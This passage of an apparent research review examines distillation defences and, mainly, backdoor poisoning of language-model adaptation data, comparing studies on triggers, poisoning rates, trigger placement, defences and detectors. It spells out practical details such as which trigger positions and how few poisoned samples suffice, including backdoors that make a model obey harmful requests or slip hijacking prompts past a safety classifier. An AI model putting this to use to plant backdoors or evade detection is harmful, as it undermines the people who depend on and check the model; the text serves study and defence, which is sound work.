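OpenAI has published a similar result. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning in the company's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. He objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. The defence is also partial, because a copier can still train on summaries and final answers, and in Anthropic's experiment that was enough for 71.8%.

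A classifier returns only the label its users need, so there is no reasoning to hide. The remaining option is to make the labels less useful to someone copying the model. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but they also report that some distillers check the quality of the answers to detect this.

Wang and colleagues tested a version that treats every user alike. The owner trains two LoRA adapters that are both accurate but differ as much as possible in the probabilities they assign, then picks one at random for each query. On the bird dataset, with the same base model, this cut the accuracy of an older attack's surrogate from 70.9% to 20.8%. It was much less effective against their own more elaborate attack, whose surrogate's accuracy fell by only 9.6%. An owner could try the same idea with two soft prompts or two sets of demonstrations, but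 an honest customer who submits the same text twice may get two different labels.

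## Backdoors: poisoning the adaptation data

Firms often get adaptation data from customers, contractors or public sources, and any of these could supply examples designed to plant a backdoor. Suppose an insurer trains a classifier on past claims, and a contractor has labelled every claim that contains a certain odd word as "routine". That word is the backdoor's trigger. The classifier may learn to sort ordinary claims correctly and still label any claim with the trigger "routine". The insurer's accuracy tests would probably miss this, because ordinary claims don't contain the word.

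### How the study planted its backdoors

Wen and colleagues assumed only that the attacker can poison the adaptation data. They copied some examples, put the word "Hikigane" (Japanese for "trigger") at the start of each copy, and changed its label to class 0. They then added the copies to the clean data and adapted the model as usual. Each original stayed in the data with its correct label, so the trigger was the only difference between the two versions of a text.

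For LoRA and soft prompt tuning, the poisoning rate ranged from 0.1 to 0.75. Going by the team's description, this rate is the number of poisoned copies divided by the number of original samples, so LoRA on DBPedia trained on 30 to 225 poisoned copies alongside its 300 originals. For in-context learning, the team poisoned one, two or three of the four demonstrations. To give the attack the best chance of working, they used only texts from other classes, so every poisoned demonstration had a false label.

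"Last One Standing" leaves out SST-2 because of a loss of accuracy. An owner would notice that loss, so the attack would have failed there as a backdoor.

### Reading the two scores

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs that the model assigns to class 0 when every input contains the trigger. Utility is the model's accuracy on the unaltered test inputs.

The success rate also counts inputs that belong in class 0 anyway. A perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would therefore score 1 in 14, or about 7%, on a balanced DBPedia test set, and 1 in 4 on AGNews. Guessing gives the same scores. If g is the share of test inputs in class 0 and the model is otherwise accurate, then:

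share of other inputs redirected = (success rate − g) / (1 − g)

A success rate of 40% on AGNews would mean that the trigger redirected only 20% of the inputs it could have redirected.

This also affects the summary figure, which subtracts the success rate from 1. Before normalisation, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 0.93 on DBPedia but 0.75 on AGNews.

Utility is an odd choice for the figure's other backdoor axis. It doesn't show how much the poisoning reduced accuracy, so a method that was less accurate to begin with scores lower even if the poisoning did it no harm. An attacker also wants high utility. Wen and colleagues describe a backdoor as more effective when the poisoned model's accuracy stays close to a clean model's, so a model with a perfect backdoor and no loss of accuracy would score very well on this axis.

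### The 2023 results

With GPT2-XL on DBPedia, AGNews and TREC, the attack on LoRA and soft prompt tuning became more successful as the poisoning rate rose, while utility fell slightly. Against in-context learning, its success rate stayed close to random guessing, regardless of how many demonstrations were poisoned. The pattern was the same for GPT2 and LLaMA on DBPedia. Poisoning the first demonstration worked only very slightly better than poisoning the last.

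Even three poisoned demonstrations had surprisingly little effect. They made three of the four labels in the prompt class 0, so the models' bias towards common labels should have produced more class 0 answers even if the models had learned nothing about the trigger.

Wen and colleagues suggest that four demonstrations are too few to outweigh what the model already knows. They find support in work by Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* studied a different attacker, a dishonest provider that trains the backdoor into the base model before anyone writes a prompt. Kandpal's team then gave the model four-demonstration prompts with wording it had not seen during the poisoning. With a 6-billion-parameter model, the trigger sent 100% of inputs from other classes to the attacker's class on SST-2 and TREC, 81% on DBPedia and 59% on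 AGNews.

A backdoor in the weights can survive a clean prompt, so a firm that chooses in-context learning to avoid poisoned training data is still exposed to a poisoned base model. But this is weak evidence that a poisoned prompt can't mislead a clean model, because demonstrations could change how a model treats a trigger. When Kandpal and colleagues put the trigger in the demonstrations and kept the correct labels, the backdoor became much less effective. The change was smaller in larger models, which fits the idea that they rely more on what they learned in training.

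### Poisoned demonstrations that do work

*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes ICLAttack, in which the attacker poisons only the prompt. The attack had an average success rate of 95.0% on three datasets with OPT, a family of open models from Meta.

Each prompt held about 10 or 12 demonstrations, and the team poisoned four to six of them. They added the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." to the end of some demonstrations from the target class and left the labels correct, so a reviewer checking the labels would find no errors. They then added the same sentence to test inputs from other classes and counted how many the model put in the target class. In a second version, the trigger was a change in the wording that introduces the label. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changed, even on SST-2, so a backdoor can be stealthy even in a two-class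 task.

These success rates exclude inputs already in the target class, so an accurate model with no backdoor would score close to zero. With clean demonstrations, the three OPT models tested assigned only 1% to 3% of SST-2 inputs containing the trigger sentence to the target class.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the trigger and its position. These are some of their success rates on SST-2:

| Trigger | Position in the text | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-30B |
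|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | End | 98.68% | 99.78% | 85.15% |
| Sentence | Start | 9.90% | 36.19% | 11.00% |
| Sentence | Random | 15.29% | 19.80% | 9.02% |
| Rare word | End | 40.37% | 85.04% | 23.10% |

Wen and colleagues' 2023 attack may have failed because of its trigger and the small number of demonstrations it poisoned. The trigger was a single word at the start of the text, and ICLAttack was less successful with either choice. A trigger at the end of a demonstration comes right before the label, which may make it easier for the model to link the two. Wen and colleagues also poisoned at most three demonstrations, while ICLAttack's success rate stayed above 90% only when more than four were poisoned.

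The results also depend on how success is measured. On OPT-1.3B, which is about the size of GPT2-XL, a sentence at the start redirected 9.90% of inputs from the other class. By the 2023 measure, that would be about 55% on a balanced two-class task, very close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This explanation is an inference, because the two studies also used different models, prompt lengths and labels. Repeating the 2023 test with the trigger moved to the end would check it directly.

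The attackers also differ in how much they control. ICLAttack assumes an attacker who builds the prompt, such as the vendor of a spam filter whose customers can only submit messages. A contractor who adds a few bad records to a large pool has much less control, and none of those records may ever reach the prompt.

### Clean demonstrations as a defence

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, explain such attacks with a simple model. They suppose that a language model picks up two patterns from a poisoned prompt: the real task, and a rule that the trigger means the target class. R is the probability that the model gives to the task pattern, divided by the probability that it gives to the backdoor pattern. They derive an upper limit:

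attack success ≤ 1 / (1 + R)

If the model assigns the two patterns equal probability, R is 1 and the attack can succeed at most 50% of the time. If it assigns the task pattern three times the probability of the other, R is 3 and the limit is 25%. For the attack to succeed 99.78% of the time, R would have to be about 0.002 or lower.

In this model, poisoned demonstrations lower R and clean ones raise it. Suppose R starts at 1 and each extra clean demonstration multiplies it by 1.2. Six of them would raise R to about 3 and lower the limit from 50% to about 25%.

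The result depends on strong assumptions. The language model must follow either the task pattern, which always gives the correct answer, or the backdoor pattern, which always gives the attacker's answer. The proof also treats the probabilities of the two patterns as independent, which is hard to accept if there are only two, because the probabilities must then add up to 1 and each determines the other. R depends only on the demonstrations, although a trigger in the new input could also push the model towards the backdoor. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining the attack than for guaranteeing a level of safety.

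The defence adds clean demonstrations to the suspect prompt. Half are texts similar to those already in it, and half are texts that the model labels correctly with high confidence. Ren and colleagues found that six gave a good balance between protection and prompt length. On SST-2, the defence had these effects against ICLAttack:

| Model | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
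|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 99.78% | 30.36% | 91.27% | 86.33% |
| Llama-2 7B | 93.26% | 33.11% | 92.63% | 93.39% |
| OPT-66B | 100.00% | 76.35% | 87.64% | 68.59% |

The defence helped in every case, but on the largest model most of the attack's effect remained and accuracy fell by 19 points. The defence also needs examples that the firm knows are clean. A firm that has them could write a new prompt from them and discard the old one, so the defence makes most sense when the prompt comes from elsewhere, such as a shared template.

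Ren and colleagues also ran ICLAttack without any defence on two commercial models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old. With SST-2, its success rate was 6.86% on GPT-3.5 and 7.16% on GPT-4o. With AGNews, the rates were 5.58% and 11.78%. The very high rates on OPT therefore don't carry over to every model.

### How much poison training needs

For LoRA and soft prompt tuning, the weakness of the 2023 test is its high poisoning rates. Wen and colleagues tried no rate below 10%. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work mostly used 5% or less, on the assumption that an attacker who doesn't control the training can influence only a small part of the data and must avoid notice. From Wen and colleagues' results alone, a firm might conclude that a large, mostly clean dataset is safe.

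Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, give strong reasons to doubt this. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more data for the larger ones. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

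The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to the 2023 study's setting. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples and changed little when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A poisoning rate of 1% could therefore be harmless in a small dataset but dangerous in a large one.

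This also complicates the comparison between LoRA and soft prompt tuning. At a rate of 0.1, LoRA trained on 30 poisoned copies for both DBPedia and TREC, while soft prompt tuning trained on 80 and 90 respectively because it had more data. If the number of poisoned copies matters most, the attacker had a considerable advantage against soft prompt tuning at every rate on these datasets.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, ran a test very close to the 2023 design, using LoRA at rank 16, adding poisoned copies to the clean data and putting the trigger at the start of the text. The test trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The training set had 546 clean examples. With 10 poisoned examples added, the trigger got 1.7% of the hijacking attempts past the classifier. With 20, the average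 over three runs was 73%, and with 25, or about 4% of the data, it was 100% in the initial run. Accuracy on clean prompts stayed at about 95%, even though this task, like SST-2, has only two classes. This suggests that the damage to SST-2 in 2023 came from the large amount of poisoned data or some other feature of the set-up.

The attack needed even less poisoned data on a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Five poisoned examples gave a 58% success rate, and success reached its maximum by 15 examples. The trigger phrase cited a numbered internet standard, but citing other standards in the same series also triggered the backdoor in the smaller Qwen.

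Lelle also found that smaller adapters are harder to poison. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack's average success rate was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, with nearly the same clean accuracy. Soft prompt tuning trains far fewer parameters than any of these adapters, so it might need more poisoned examples, but Lelle didn't test this.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told one model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists with LoRA, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned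 Michael, and never otherwise. More training on the 5,000 lists alone didn't have this effect.

Their explanation is that, in the poisoned lists, the name always appears together with the number task, so training can't separate the two. Clean lists show the task without the name, which leaves the name as the likely cause of the odd behaviour. A simple statistical model captures the idea. With p poisoned examples and n clean ones of the same kind, the share of the behaviour that passes to the new model is:

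L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 if there are no clean examples and about 0.76 if there are 100,000.

The 2023 study found that success rose with the poisoning rate, and the two results are compatible. Its poisoned data always included the clean originals, so the model could tell the trigger from the task at every rate. Its false labels also showed the attacker's behaviour openly, while the number lists hid it. In a test with images of digits, Clarke and colleagues poisoned some digits by adding a white patch and labelling them 7. The patch nearly always worked on the kinds of digit they had poisoned, with or without clean data. For the other digits, clean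 data raised the success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

The effect has limits. With 100,000 clean lists, the language model still needed about 500 poisoned ones, and unrelated clean data helped much less or not at all. Success fell again when the poison was so rare that a typical training batch contained none. Nearly all the language-model tests used LoRA on two small models.

If a firm checks a suspicious batch of data in isolation, it may find nothing. Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 lists would have passed such a check. Testing the finished model reveals more, but the tester has to find something close to the trigger. Lelle built a detector that adds many different phrases to the start of ordinary inputs and looks for unusual changes in the answers. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned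 adapters without a false alarm, but it did much worse against a different trigger made of common English words. A second detector, which inspects the adapter's weights and needs no guesses about the trigger, was perfect on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, but its AUC was only 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter version.
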